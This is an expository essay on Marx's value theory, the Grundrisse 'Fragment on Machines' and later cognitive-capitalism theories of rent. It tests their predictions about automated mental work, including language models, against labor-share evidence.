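# Marxian and post-workerist predictions about automated mental work, tested against the evidence on AI

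## Value, surplus value, rent and the labor share

Marxian theories of automated mental work are about who benefits when workers' knowledge and skill pass into machines. Karl Marx wrote about this in private notebooks in the winter of 1857-58 and again in *Capital*, whose first volume came out in 1867. From the 1960s on, Italian and later French theorists used the notebooks to explain office work, software and the internet. Now that AI systems write code and answer customers, researchers can check some of these theories' claims against data. Most of the claims rest on concepts from *Capital*, chiefly value, surplus value and rent. The official statistic closest to these concepts is the labor share, the percentage of output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits.

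### Value and surplus value

Marx began *Capital* with the commodity, a thing made for sale. In the opening section, *The Two Factors of a Commodity*, he distinguished its use value, which is its usefulness to somebody, from its value, which is the labor time society needs to produce it. He argued that this labor time is what makes a coat and a heap of iron comparable in exchange. Only "socially necessary" time counts, meaning the time a product takes under the normal conditions of the day, with average skill and effort, so working slowly on a shirt does not make it more valuable. When power looms came to England, Marx wrote, they probably halved the labor needed to weave yarn into cloth. Hand-loom weavers worked as long and as well as before, but an hour of their work now counted as half an hour, so their cloth lost half its value.

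In Marx's theory, employers buy labor power, a person's capacity to work, for a day or a week. Its value depends on the labor time needed to produce the goods the worker lives on. In *Capital Volume 1*, Marx specified the goods "habitually required" by the average worker, which includes customary needs as well as survival, and he added the cost of developing the worker's capacity to work. Training therefore raises the value of labor power, and a machine that makes the training unnecessary lowers it.

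Workers spend part of the working day producing the equivalent of their wage. Marx called this necessary labor. The rest of the day is surplus labor, and the value they add in that time is surplus value, which belongs to the employer.

Marx divides an employer's outlay into constant capital, the money spent on materials and equipment, and variable capital, the money spent on wages. In his account, materials and equipment only transfer their existing value to the product. In his example, an employer spends £410 on constant capital and £90 on variable capital, £500 in all, and ends up with goods worth £590. The £410 reappears in the price. It includes £54 for wear on machinery worth £1,054, since a machine transfers only the value it loses. The other £180 is new value, of which £90 covers wages and £90 is surplus value. The rate of surplus value, the ratio of surplus value to wages, is therefore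 100%, while the return on the whole outlay is 18%.

A machine therefore adds no new value, however much it can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marx offered no argument for the premise that only labor creates surplus value, and one could build a "corn theory of value" of the same form, with corn as the special commodity. This is a serious objection to any prediction that requires labor to be the sole source of value, such as the prediction that capitalism will break down once machines do most of the work. It matters much less for claims about how income is divided between workers and owners, because anyone can state those claims in money and check them without settling what value is.

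### From the rate of surplus value to the labor share

If a worker produces the value of their wage in 5 hours of an 8-hour day, the other 3 hours are surplus labor. The rate of surplus value is then 3/5, or 60%, and the worker's share of the new value is 5/8, or 62.5%.

The employer can raise the surplus by lengthening the day. At 10 hours, with the wage unchanged, the rate is 5/5 and labor's share is 50%. Marx called the gain from a longer day absolute surplus value. Relative surplus value comes from shortening the necessary part instead. If the food, clothing and housing that used to take 5 hours to produce now take 4, an 8-hour day leaves 4 hours of surplus. The rate is again 1 and the share again 50%, but this time the worker puts in no extra hours and takes home the same goods as before. In general, with s for surplus value and v for wages:

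labor's share = v / (v + s) = 1 / (1 + s/v)

The worker in the second case loses share without getting poorer because wages still buy the same basket of goods. If workers had won a basket 25% larger, matching the rise in productivity, necessary labor would have returned to 5 hours and their share to 62.5%. With a basket 10% larger, necessary labor would be 4.4 hours and the share 55%. So the prediction that labor's share falls as productivity rises holds only if real wages lag behind productivity, which workers' bargaining power can prevent.

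Marx knew the formula that expresses surplus value as a share of new value, but he disliked it. That share can never reach 100%, whereas the rate of surplus value can. He cited an estimate that the English farm laborer got a quarter of the product and the farmer three quarters, which is a rate of 300%. He also thought that shares make worker and employer look like partners dividing a joint product, when the employer has bought the worker's working day. He accepted, though, that either figure can be converted into the other. The conversion isn't linear. A fall in labor's share from 62.5% to 50% raises the rate from 60% to 100%, and a further fall to 37.5% raises it to 167%.

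Marx argued that an individual employer raises productivity to gain extra surplus value, not to lower workers' living costs. In his example, an article normally sells for a shilling, or twelve pence. One employer finds a method that doubles daily output and cuts the cost of labor and materials to ninepence per article. Selling at tenpence undercuts every rival and still leaves an extra penny on each article, so the day's surplus value rises from one shilling to three. The gain lasts only until competitors adopt the method and the price drops to ninepence. The lower price also reduces workers' living costs, and with them the value of labor power, if workers buy the article or something made with it, but not if the article is a luxury.

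### Why official figures match only roughly

The official American labor share is workers' compensation divided by output in nonfarm businesses, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Estimating the US labor share*. It resembles v/(v + s) but is not the same.

The treatment of depreciation makes a large difference to the labor share. The Bureau's measure of output includes the value of equipment that wears out during the year, which Marx counted as constant capital, not new value. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis 2023) reports employees' compensation of $11.4 trillion in the American accounts for 2019. That was about 63% of national income after subtracting depreciation and 53% before. The choice matters less for trends. *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World* (Karabarbounis and Neiman 2014) found that the two versions generally declined together in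 most countries over four decades. But firms have been moving toward software and computers, which lose value quickly, and Karabarbounis points out that this alone tends to lower the share measured before subtracting depreciation.

Sales taxes and import duties are part of the price of output but are neither wages nor profit. In his analysis of a farm's accounts for 1815, Marx included tithes and taxes in surplus value. Karabarbounis divides sales taxes and import duties between labor and capital in proportion to their other income.

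Self-employed people earn a mixture of pay for their work and return on their property, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this put their estimated pay above their entire income, which is impossible. The economists Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, whose work the Bureau cites, traced about a third of the measured decline in the labor share to this assumption. A chief executive's salary counts entirely as labor compensation, as do the stock options that executives cash in. A Marxist would want to count some of that as capital income instead.

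Prices also differ from values. Labor-intensive industries are not the most profitable, as they would be if goods sold at their values and only labor produced a surplus. Marx conceded that prices differ from values systematically, and in the third volume of *Capital* he tried to derive prices from values, which economists call the transformation problem. His solution has technical faults, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and later repairs have awkward side effects. The division of money income in a single firm or industry may therefore be a poor guide to how its workers' day divides between necessary and surplus labor. The formula is more reliable for a whole economy, and for changes over decades than for a change of a percentage point or two.

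### Rent and profit

For Marx, profit, interest and rent are all portions of surplus value, so a theory of rent concerns who collects it and on what grounds. The economist Vercellone (2008), in *The new articulation of wages, rent and profit in cognitive capitalism*, describes rent as income from owning something and restricting access to it. Rent begins when someone takes private possession of what people had used in common, as English landowners did when they enclosed common land. It depends on scarcity, often artificial, and its recipient has no function in production.

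Profit is harder to define. Vercellone reports two serious arguments for distinguishing it from rent: capitalists organize the work, and they reinvest their earnings in new capacity. Both arguments fit a nineteenth-century mill owner better than a shareholder who has no role in running the factory and collects dividends much as a landlord collects rent. Adam Smith had already observed that profit is not a wage for supervision. Vercellone also argues that profit as a whole is turning into rent, a much stronger claim that needs its own evidence.

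Rent and extra surplus value can look identical in a company's accounts because both appear as an unusually high margin. They differ in whether rivals can copy the advantage behind it. A manufacturer with a cheaper process earns extra surplus value until its rivals adopt that process. If a patent prevents them from adopting it, the continuing margin is rent, even though the process and the goods are the same.

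### From Marx's notebooks to cognitive capitalism

Marx's notebooks of 1857-58, the *Grundrisse*, were first published in Moscow in 1939, then in Berlin in 1953, and in a complete English translation only in 1973. The Italian Marxist Raniero Panzieri gave their pages on machinery the title "Fragment on Machines" when he printed them in 1964 in *Quaderni Rossi*, the journal of workerism (*operaismo*). Matteo Pasquinelli traces this history in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*. The workerists saw workers' struggles, such as sabotage and refusal to work on the assembly line, as the force that pushes employers to reorganize production. Antonio Negri lectured on the Fragment in Paris in 1978. In 1990 the philosopher Paolo Virno turned to its phrase "general intellect", Marx's term for society's shared knowledge once it has become a direct force of production.

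Virno wryly compared readers of the Fragment to the hero of a western who quotes the Old Testament whenever he is in a tight spot. He said militants had cited it in the 1960s against the supposed neutrality of science in industry, in the 1970s against the cult of labor in socialist states, and in the 1980s to make sense of the economy that came after the assembly line. Readers who use a text this freely can find support in it for many different outcomes.

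Post-workerism, as the current is called from the 1980s on, shifted the focus to knowledge and communication as work. The closely related theory of cognitive capitalism holds that since the 1970s capital has profited mainly from knowledge produced by workers and society. Jeon's *Cognitive Capitalism or Cognition in Capitalism* dates the theory as a separate line of research to a 1999 symposium in Amiens. Its proponents, among them Vercellone, Yann Moulier-Boutang and Antonella Corsani, drew on post-workerism and on the French regulation school, which divides the history of capitalism into periods, each with its own pattern of growth. Some in this line, such as Karakilic (2015) in *The Limits of Cognitive Capitalism*, speak of a "third capitalism" after the mercantile and industrial ones. Jeon, a Marxist, thinks no such break occurred and argues that Marx's theory of value can account for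 knowledge.

### What counts as support

A result supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories make that result less likely. Suppose a falling labor share had an 80% chance under Marx's theory and also under a theory that attributes the fall to foreign trade. Seeing the share fall would not change the odds between the two theories. If the chance under the trade theory were only 20%, the same observation would multiply the odds in favor of Marx's theory by four.

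Karabarbounis sorts the proposed causes of the labor share's decline into technology, product markets, labor markets, capital markets and globalization. Most economists who defend one of these explanations don't use the concept of surplus value. Marx predicted a fall in the share, so its absence would count against him, but a fall alone does little to favor his theory over the others. Observations are more useful where the theories imply different results. For example, a drug company's margin might collapse in the month its patent lapses, while its factory and managers stay the same. We would expect this if the margin was rent, but it would be hard to explain if the margin was a reward for running the factory well.

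Jeon reports that when critics showed that industrial labor still takes up a large part of all working hours, defenders of cognitive capitalism replied that the transition was still under way and that its direction was what mattered. They may be right about the direction. But a tendency with no date or threshold is compatible with almost any figure, so no figure can do much to confirm it.

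## Marx's 1858 notes on machines and what they predict

Marx predicted that machines will end production for exchange, but he gave no date or threshold for when this would happen. He made the prediction in February 1858, in the part of the *Grundrisse* now called *The Fragment on Machines*, pages 690 to 712 of the English edition. The notes are rough, and he breaks off to quarrel with other economists and returns to the same point several pages later. The notes are mainly about fixed capital, the equipment that an employer keeps in the production process until it wears out.

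### From divided tasks to machines

In the *Grundrisse*, Marx thought that most machines had developed from the division of labor. An employer divides a craft into small operations and gives each worker one. The operations become more and more mechanical, until a mechanism can take the worker's place. Marx allowed that inventors can also design machines directly from the laws of mechanics and chemistry, and he noticed that invention was turning into a business. Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, traces the idea that machines develop from the division of labor to Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines, whose work Marx was already using in 1847.

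The result of work with a hand tool depends on the worker's skill. Marx wrote that a machine is itself the "virtuoso", while the worker passes its action on to the material and guards against stoppages. The employer then has no reason to pay for dexterity, which loses its value even if the worker still has it. Marx gave this as the reason workers fought machinery.

Workers don't have the science behind the machine in their heads. Marx wrote in the *Grundrisse* that employers get the benefit of scientific progress "free of charge". He was more exact in *Capital*, where he pointed out that once physicists had discovered how an electric current magnetizes iron, the law cost nothing, but using it for telegraphy took expensive apparatus.

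Marx gave two descriptions of the workers who remain in automated production. On one page they are "conscious linkages" in an automatic system, and the movement of the machinery dictates what they do. A few pages later the human being steps aside from production and becomes its "watchman and regulator", and wealth depends on people's shared understanding of nature and their mastery of it. Someone who clears jams on a production line is a linkage, while an engineer running a chemical plant is closer to a regulator. Both supervise machinery, so a finding that more people supervise machines doesn't show whether they have gained or lost skill.

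### From labor time to free time

As machinery improves, output depends less on hours of work and more on science and equipment. Marx wrote of a "monstrous disproportion" between the labor time and the product. In *Capital*, he calculated that operatives on power-driven spinning mules turned 366 pounds of cotton into yarn in 150 hours of labor, compared with 27,000 hours on spinning wheels.

Marx argued that once direct labor, the work of the people at the machines, is no longer the main source of wealth, labor time must stop being the measure of wealth, and exchange value must stop being the measure of use value. Production based on exchange value would then break down. He called capital a "moving contradiction" because employers keep cutting the labor time in each product while labor time remains the only measure of what they accumulate. He believed that the productive forces they develop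 by doing so would blow the foundation of the system "sky-high".

Afterwards, society would measure its wealth in free time. Marx quoted an 1821 pamphlet's claim that a nation is truly wealthy when people work 6 hours a day instead of 12. Machinery makes such a day possible, but employers turn the time it saves into more surplus labor, so people with the most advanced machinery work longer than they did with the crudest tools. Marx wrote that the saved time can become free time only if the mass of workers take possession of their own surplus labor, but he didn't describe how they would do it. Still, this condition makes the outcome depend on what workers do, which is hard to reconcile with a reading in which capitalism ends on its own.

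### Where "general intellect" came from

The phrase "general intellect" occurs once in the German manuscript, where Marx wrote it in English. He argued that the growth of fixed capital indicates how far social knowledge has become a direct force of production and how far the general intellect has come to control the conditions of social life. Virno thought the phrase echoed Aristotle and Rousseau. Pasquinelli instead proposes the utopian socialist William Thompson as the source, whose *Inquiry into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* was published in London in 1824.

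His evidence starts with a footnote in the chapter of *Capital* on the division of labor. Marx wrote there about knowledge that confronts workers as somebody else's property, and he cited Thompson's remark that knowledge can become an instrument "detached from labour and opposed to it". So Marx certainly knew Thompson's book by 1867, and the book shares the Fragment's theme. It also contains the words "general intellect", along with "general knowledge" and other phrases close to those in the notebooks. The phrase "general intellect" is weaker evidence because other people were using it too. In 1828, during a campaign for popular education, *The London Magazine* reported great progress in the "general intellect of the country".

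Thompson believed that knowledge, unlike other wealth, multiplies as it spreads. He also accused factory owners of keeping workers ignorant of how the machines worked. By the time of *Capital*, Marx had dropped the phrase "general intellect" and wrote of the "collective worker", the combined workforce whose division of labor the machine copies. Pasquinelli thinks Marx distrusted talk of mental labor because it glorified the gifted artisan and the brave engineer over collective work.

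### Heinrich's objection to the breakdown

The most thorough attack on the breakdown prediction comes from a Marx scholar. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, accepts that machinery and applied science were spreading, as any observer in the 1850s could see. He then reduces the rest of the argument to a chain of four deductions:

- direct labor disappears from production;
- it is therefore no longer the great source of wealth;
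- labor time is therefore no longer the measure of wealth;
- capitalist production therefore collapses.

Heinrich rejects all four, mostly because Marx had not yet separated concrete labor from abstract labor. Concrete labor is a particular kind of work, such as weaving, that makes a particular useful thing. Abstract labor is the same work counted only as a portion of society's total labor, as it is when people exchange their products. Marx first drew the distinction clearly in 1859, a year after the Fragment.

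The claim about the source of wealth depends on what wealth means. If it means useful things, labor was never the only great source, since fertile soil and good tools also contribute. If it means value, the source is abstract labor, including the labor that went into building the machine. Suppose a length of cloth used to take 10 hours of weaving and loom wear worth 2 hours of labor. A better loom cuts the weaving to 1 hour and raises the wear to 3 hours. Direct labor falls from 83% of the total to 25%. The cloth's value falls by two thirds, from 12 hours to 4, but labor time is still its measure.

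Heinrich adds that value was never measured by the hours a particular person works. An hour of a hand-loom weaver's work, for example, had already come to count as half an hour. He also finds no reasoning that leads from a difficulty in measuring value to the collapse of capitalist production, and he is amazed that Marx didn't notice this gap.

He attributes the lapse to when Marx wrote the notes. Marx and Engels had written that a new revolution could come only after a new crisis, and when a crisis of the world market began in 1857, Marx hurried to finish his book, afraid that he would be too late. The crisis soon passed without a revolution and left capitalism stronger. Twenty years later, when a correspondent pressed him to finish *Capital*, Marx replied that he had to wait for the current crisis to peak, because it showed new phenomena that he didn't yet understand.

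Heinrich uses the theory of *Capital* to criticize the notebooks, so his argument may not persuade readers who reject the labor theory of value. But those readers have no reason to expect the breakdown either, because it depends on labor being the measure of value. One version of the prediction survives his criticism. If no labor went into producing anything, including machines, then on the premises of *Capital* there would be no new value and no surplus value. That would require all labor to disappear, and Marx's evidence showed only that machines were displacing some of it.

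### When an employer buys the machine

Heinrich answers the claim that direct labor will disappear by drawing on the chapter on machinery in *Capital*. A machine gradually passes its own value on to the goods it makes. If a machine costs £10,000 and makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out, it adds £1 to the cost of each piece. An employer therefore replaces workers with it only if it saves more than £1 in wages per piece.

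The employer compares the machine's cost with the wages it replaces, not with all the labor it replaces. Suppose a piece takes an hour by hand, and in that hour the worker earns 90p and adds £1.80 of new value, a rate of surplus value of 100%. Replacing £1.80 worth of labor with a machine containing £1 worth per piece would save society labor, but the employer would pay £1 to save 90p in wages. Marx made the same point with a machine that costs £3,000, as much as a year's wages for the 150 men it displaces. Even at that price, it contains much less labor than the men would have performed.

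Low wages therefore keep machines out. Marx reported that the English didn't use an American stone-breaking machine because their stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. Some English woolen mills replaced children with machines only after the Factory Acts forced them to hire two sets of children, each for half the day, and parents refused to accept less pay for a half day. Marx also saw that workers who lose their jobs to machines crowd into other trades and push down wages there, making machines less worthwhile in those trades.

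So mechanization partly slows itself. But the condition is a weaker permanent limit than Heinrich suggests because, as Marx also observed, machines get cheaper once machines make them. If the price in the example falls from £10,000 to £1,000, the machine adds 10p per piece, and replacing the worker who costs 90p now saves money. The condition helps to explain where and when employers mechanize, but it sets no minimum amount of labor that production must keep. It also applies to software that a firm rents by the task. The fee plus the wages of anyone who has to check the result must be less than the wages the software saves.

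### How *Capital* resolves the contradiction

In *Capital*, Marx returns to the "moving contradiction" through a riddle that François Quesnay, an eighteenth-century French economist, had put to his opponents. If capitalists care only about exchange value, why do they keep trying to lower the exchange value of their goods? Marx answered that they care about the surplus value in the goods, which higher productivity can raise even as the goods get cheaper. In his example, cheaper living costs cut wages from 5 to 3 of the 6 shillings that a day's work adds. Labor's share drops from 83% to 50%, and capitalism doesn't break down. Marx called this gain relative surplus value, and he now treated what had looked like a fatal contradiction in 1858 as an ordinary source of profit.

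Marx also pointed out in *Capital* that less labor per article need not mean less total labor. A worker who becomes ten times as productive may still work 12 hours a day and make 1,200 articles instead of 120. The breakdown argument requires labor to shrink across production as a whole, but the disproportion Marx describes in the Fragment is between labor and its output.

Heinrich argues that in 1858 Marx could not explain why machinery suits capital, because his concept of relative surplus value was still rudimentary. I think that underrates the notebooks.

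Marx had worked the idea out in fractions in an earlier notebook of the *Grundrisse*. If a worker needs half the day to produce a day's subsistence, doubling productivity cuts that to a quarter, and the surplus rises from a half to three quarters of the day. Another doubling raises it to seven eighths, a gain of an eighth compared with the previous quarter. Each doubling adds less surplus than the last, and Marx speculated that at the extreme, further productivity gains would become irrelevant to capital.

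This is a better argument for a limit than the one about measurement, since it doesn't depend on confusing two kinds of labor. But it doesn't imply a collapse, because a firm that undercuts its rivals earns extra surplus value even when employers as a whole have little left to gain. Marx also noted that his results were correct only in abstraction.

### Spence's criticism and Negri's defense

For Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, the trouble goes well beyond the breakdown. Spence, a former trade union negotiator, argues that enthusiasts have mistaken the subject of the Fragment. Every society has a general intellect, its own body of shared knowledge, and what was new in Marx's day was an apparatus of machinery that could absorb so much of it. Even the title misleads, in his view, because Marx was describing a single system of machinery and not a collection of machines. (Spence credits the Italian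 title to the translator, Renato Solmi, and not to Panzieri.)

Spence also finds the Fragment's treatment of value too narrow. In *Capital*, goods that nobody buys lose their value, whereas in the Fragment value is created on the factory floor, as if sales didn't matter. Marx examined no particular industry or country in these pages. In the machinery chapter of *Capital*, by contrast, he discusses specific trades and acts of Parliament, and how machines affect men, women and children differently. Spence concludes that the Fragment was a thought experiment that failed. In the same months, Marx was writing newspaper articles in which he explained the actual crisis by trade, money and debt, without mentioning a crisis of value inside the factory. Spence thinks the Fragment has little to offer the debate on cognitive capitalism.

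Negri wanted people to read the *Grundrisse* for itself and not as a draft of *Capital*. Hardt and Mezzadra (2025) explain in *On Marx's Grundrisse and Toni Negri's Marx Beyond Marx* that the notebooks gave him and many others a way to address a crisis in Marxism in the 1970s. Negri recalled turning to *Capital* for help in organizing factory workers, finding it difficult, and then recognizing a new power in the *Grundrisse*. He complained that Marxists had used *Capital* to turn criticism into economic theory, with no room for workers as people who act. In the lectures of *Marx Beyond Marx*, he treated the Fragment as the point where the notebooks' argument is complete, and most of what follows it as a supplement.

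This defense has some merit. A later work isn't automatically better, and Heinrich grants that some connections became harder to see on the way to *Capital*. Marx's remark that workers must take possession of their surplus labor also counts against Spence, who finds no suggestion in the Fragment that they would do so on their own initiative. But reading the notes on their own terms doesn't explain why a failure of measurement would lead to a collapse. It is easier to defend Marx's account of how machines take over divided tasks, devalue skill and leave workers supervising. That account doesn't depend on the collapse, or even on the labor theory of value, and neither Heinrich nor Spence refutes it.

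### Four predictions and where they come from

| Prediction | Where Marx made it | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The Fragment | Workers spend less time on the task itself and more on overseeing machines |
| Devaluation | The Fragment and *Capital* | Employers pay less for a skill once a machine can replace it |
| Falling share | *Capital*, with the arithmetic in an earlier notebook | Wages lag behind productivity, and labor's share of income drops |
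| Breakdown | The Fragment only | Labor time stops governing value, and production for exchange gives way |

*Capital* adds a second cause of devaluation. Where machines make muscular strength unnecessary, employers can hire women and children, and the wage one man used to earn for his household is spread over the whole family. Marx allowed that hiring four family members might cost more than hiring the man alone, but the employer would get four days' labor instead of one. Pay per person can therefore fall even where household income rises. This can happen because more people can do the job, even if nobody's skill passes into a machine.

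The forecast that labor's share will fall comes from *Capital* and its theory of relative surplus value, but it is easy to credit to the Fragment because half of the argument is there. Marx wrote there that machinery raises the ratio of surplus labor to necessary labor, which by arithmetic lowers labor's share. He was arguing against the economist Lauderdale, who held that fixed capital creates value independently of labor, and he didn't go on to forecast how wages and profits would divide the product.

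A falling labor share also fits poorly with the breakdown, because it presupposes that firms go on selling goods, paying wages and making profits. Marx uses relative surplus value to explain how they can do so while labor per product shrinks. A lower labor share in a growing economy is therefore no sign that production for exchange is ending.

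## The cognitive-capitalism claim that profit turns into rent

Virno (2001), in *General intellect*, argued that Marx's forecast in the Fragment had come true without the collapse Marx expected. Knowledge had become the main force of production and labor time mattered less, yet employers had established new and stable forms of domination. People had experienced the time freed by machinery as redundancy, early retirement and structural unemployment. Vercellone argues that owners in such an economy keep making money by relying more and more on rent.

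### From machinery to living people

Marx identified the general intellect with fixed capital, the science built into machinery. Virno thought this left out the knowledge that exists only in people as they talk and work things out together. He included informal knowledge, imagination and ethical leanings in the general intellect. One of his examples was Fiat's factory at Melfi, where he thought production depended on both the equipment and what workers said to each other.

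Employers use people's general capacities to use language, learn, remember and think abstractly, which Virno described as competences that "cannot be objectified in machinery". He called the workforce with these abilities "mass intellectuality". His typical case was anybody who can speak, not an elite of scientists.

That claim has held up poorly, because language models now converse, write and summarize, and so automate much of the ability that Virno picked as his plainest example. A defender could reply that Virno meant the power to think, not its recorded products, which are what the models learned from. That distinction is sound, but it gives little protection to workers whose employers can buy the product without hiring them.

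Lazzarato's *Immaterial Labor* (2013), first published in the 1990s, defines immaterial labor as work that produces the "informational and cultural content" of a commodity. In the fuller definition that the website Generation Online quotes, the informational part covers the computer and communication skills that large firms now require, and the cultural part covers activities that people don't normally regard as work. For example, a technician who reprograms a production line does informational work, and customers whose taste makes a brand fashionable do cultural work.

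Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri drew a much stronger conclusion in *Empire* (2000), writing that it had become "impossible to measure labor, either by convention or by calculation" (quoted in the essay *Against Autonomy*). Negri's reason, given in *Value and Affect*, was that measurement presupposes an employer who commands the work, and workers were no longer clearly inside or outside that command. Franco Berardi, another post-workerist writer, gave the simpler reason that an employer can work out the average time it takes to make a material object, but not the time it takes to have an idea.

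### Vercellone's path from schooling to rent

Vercellone (2007), in *From Formal Subsumption to General Intellect*, considered the term "immaterial labor" too imprecise. He stressed instead that workers were regaining control of the thinking in their work, whether they made software or steel. He placed this change in a three-stage history of capitalism. From the sixteenth century to the end of the eighteenth, merchants ran the putting-out system, supplying materials to artisans who worked at home and then collecting the finished goods. The industrial revolution brought factories, where employers took knowledge away from workers and built it into machines and management. The third stage, cognitive capitalism, began with the crisis of Fordism, the assembly-line mass production that flourished after 1945. In Vercellone's view, owners are returning to the merchants' position outside the production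 process.

Vercellone traces the change to schooling more than to computers. Mass education spread knowledge through the workforce. Pensions and unemployment benefits also helped, because people with another income could choose between jobs and had time to learn. He therefore sees the core of the knowledge economy in schools, hospitals and public research, not in company laboratories.

Once workers are educated, their knowledge matters more than the knowledge built into the equipment, and they can organize their cooperation themselves. Managers set deadlines instead of assigning each task, and rely on workers' fear of losing an insecure job.

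Vercellone draws on the third volume of *Capital* to argue that managers then become superfluous. There Marx distinguished owning capital from putting it to work. In a joint-stock company, salaried managers put the shareholders' capital to work, so production no longer needs the shareholders. Marx then suggested that workers could also do without the managers. He quoted Thomas Hodgskin, who had written in 1825 that the education of mechanics was daily reducing the value of their masters' skill, because more and more people had the same knowledge. Vercellone concedes that Marx never connected this idea to the general intellect and saw it only as a distant possibility.

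Finally, Vercellone thinks many products of knowledge ought to be almost free, because they cost almost nothing to copy. Their sellers would then earn very little. Patents and copyrights prevent this by making the products artificially scarce. He points out that property here creates the scarcity that liberal economists used to justify it as a way to overcome. Large companies turn to finance and to controlling markets while production goes on without their direction, and their profit becomes hard to tell from rent.

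Vercellone gives three marks of rent: private possession of what was common, a scarcity that the payment doesn't relieve, and no function in production. These don't always occur together. Suppose a company patents a molecule that a public university discovered. The company has taken over common knowledge and made it scarce. But if it also organized the clinical trials, it had a function in production, and the definition gives no way to divide its income between profit and rent.

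He regards the decades after 1945 as an exception. Governments regulated finance, interest rates after inflation were very low, and intellectual property played a small part in industry. Profit and rent looked so different that in the early 1970s Gianni Agnelli, the head of Fiat, proposed that employers and unions ally against urban landlords, whose high rents he blamed for the wage demands in his factories.

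### A workforce divided in two

Vercellone expects owners to respond to an educated workforce by splitting it. One part is an elite in finance, business services and research that leads to patents. Employers recognize its skills, and some of its income comes from dividends and private pension funds. The rest suffer "downgrading", meaning that their pay and conditions are worse than the knowledge they use on the job would warrant. Some do routine service work, and others have insecure jobs in the knowledge industries. A test of this claim would compare people with similar education, because a gap between graduates and everyone else could reflect schooling alone.

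The forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that workers no longer need managers. If workers are so hard to replace, most of them should be able to refuse worse terms. Vercellone replies that owners use insecurity to control people whose work they can't direct. This is coherent, but it turns bad pay into evidence of workers' independence, and good pay would presumably be evidence of it too, so only evidence about who directs the work can test the autonomy prediction.

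### Pasquinelli's return to the machine

In *Vectors for Workers*, Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) says that the optimists of the knowledge society underestimated how easily knowledge work could be automated, and he treats the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as that society's symbolic end. His argument runs counter to Virno's, but he dedicated the text to Virno, who died on 7 November 2025, the day Pasquinelli gave it as a lecture in London.

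He builds on his 2023 book *The Eye of the Master*, which applied what he calls the labor theory of automation to AI. This is the idea, found in Babbage and Marx, that machines copy an existing division of labor. For example, the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided the hand calculation of logarithmic tables among workers, and Babbage tried to build de Prony's method into his Difference Engine. Dividing the work also let an employer calculate its cost, because each step could go to somebody with just enough skill for it. Babbage pointed out that a single worker doing everything would need the skill for the hardest step.

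In Pasquinelli's account, a language model extends this copying from one workshop to society as a whole. Its developers train it on a vast record of what people have written and made, instead of studying how a particular office divides its work, and it learns patterns that let it imitate many kinds of task. He calls this "the automation of automation". The theory explains well why firms can automate work that has left a large written record. It explains less well how a model can solve a problem no worker had solved, since there was no finished work to copy.

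AI companies bill by the token, which is a short word or a fragment of a word, and Pasquinelli regards tokens as units for measuring small mental tasks. He draws on a 2026 article by Paolo Caffoni that treats the splitting of text into tokens as a metric of labor. If they are right, employers now have a unit for the work that Hardt and Negri thought nobody could measure. But a token count measures how much text a model processes. It doesn't show whether a contract the model wrote is correct, or how long a person would have needed to write it.

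Pasquinelli thinks AI companies collect a "knowledge rent". They gather a society's knowledge and culture into a model and charge people for access, including workers who pay to automate part of their own jobs. For Vercellone, patents and copyrights keep rivals out. Pasquinelli puts more weight on the concentration of knowledge in models and data centers, an argument close to theories of technofeudalism and intellectual monopoly. He also points out that models from a few years ago quickly lost their value as new ones appeared. This fits a temporary lead and counts against a lasting rent, unless the same few companies can always keep newcomers out.

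He expected AI to reach a limit he called model collapse, the loss of quality when developers train models on text that other models generated. He said that this was already a problem for language models and that the social order of AI had entered a decline. Models have kept improving since then, so they provide no evidence of such a decline.

Marxists disagree about whether automation has made good jobs scarce. Pasquinelli describes a line of work, including Aaron Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work*, that blames low profits and weak investment instead. Matthew Cole (2025) objects that this view replaces technological determinism with economic determinism and neglects class struggle. The dispute matters for any test of the older predictions because a weak economy can hold down hiring and pay even where machines have not taken over workers' skills.

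### Knowledge that nobody pays for

Virno, Vercellone and Pasquinelli all hold that owners profit from knowledge without paying the people who produced it. Virno pointed to what people learn in their free time and then use at work. Marx had observed that an employer pays workers individually but also benefits from their cooperation, and Vercellone extended this from the factory to society. Pasquinelli found a precedent in Romano Alquati's research at the Olivetti computer factory in the early 1960s. Alquati noticed that workers constantly made small judgments and measurements. The information this produced gave the product its value, and management could store it and use it to control production.

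The philosopher George Caffentzis argues in *Una Crítica del Capitalismo Cognitivo* (2016), a translation of a 2013 chapter, that the work of raising and educating people increases the value of their labor power. If trained workers earn more for that reason, employers are paying for some of the knowledge they use. The claim that companies don't pay for knowledge is stronger where they obtain it without hiring the person who has it.

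### Caffentzis on profit and measurement

Caffentzis agrees with Vercellone that machines create no value, and he includes computers. According to an article on Marx (Oxford University Press, 2017), owners can easily mistake a machine for a source of value because it does bring their firm extra surplus value.

He disagrees about what makes an income count as profit. In Marx's theory, competition spreads surplus value among firms in proportion to their capital. Suppose two firms each have capital of 100 and a rate of surplus value of 100%. The automated firm spends 95 on equipment and materials and 5 on wages, so its workers create a surplus of 5. The other firm spends 85 on equipment and materials and 15 on wages, so its workers create a surplus of 15. If investors can move their money freely, they will move it until both firms earn 10. The automated firm then collects 5 that the other firm's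 workers created, which is ordinary profit in Marx's theory.

An owner who runs the works and one who has never seen it receive the same return of 10. Caffentzis concludes that owners can't turn profit into rent merely by withdrawing from production, so Vercellone's conclusion doesn't follow from his argument about management. But the equal return depends on capital and labor moving freely, and a patent can obstruct that. The rent claim can therefore still hold for the part of a firm's return that lasts because others can't enter the market.

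Caffentzis also rejects the argument from cheap copying. A film takes minutes to download, but it may have taken hundreds of people five years to make, and he puts the average cost at about $100 million. Only the cost of reproducing it has fallen to almost nothing. Suppose a firm spends $1 million writing a program and sells 100,000 copies. At $11 each, it takes in $1.1 million and earns 10%. Copyright keeps the price far above the cost of a copy, but the firm still makes only an ordinary profit. At $14 it would earn 40%, and the profit above the ordinary rate would need explaining.

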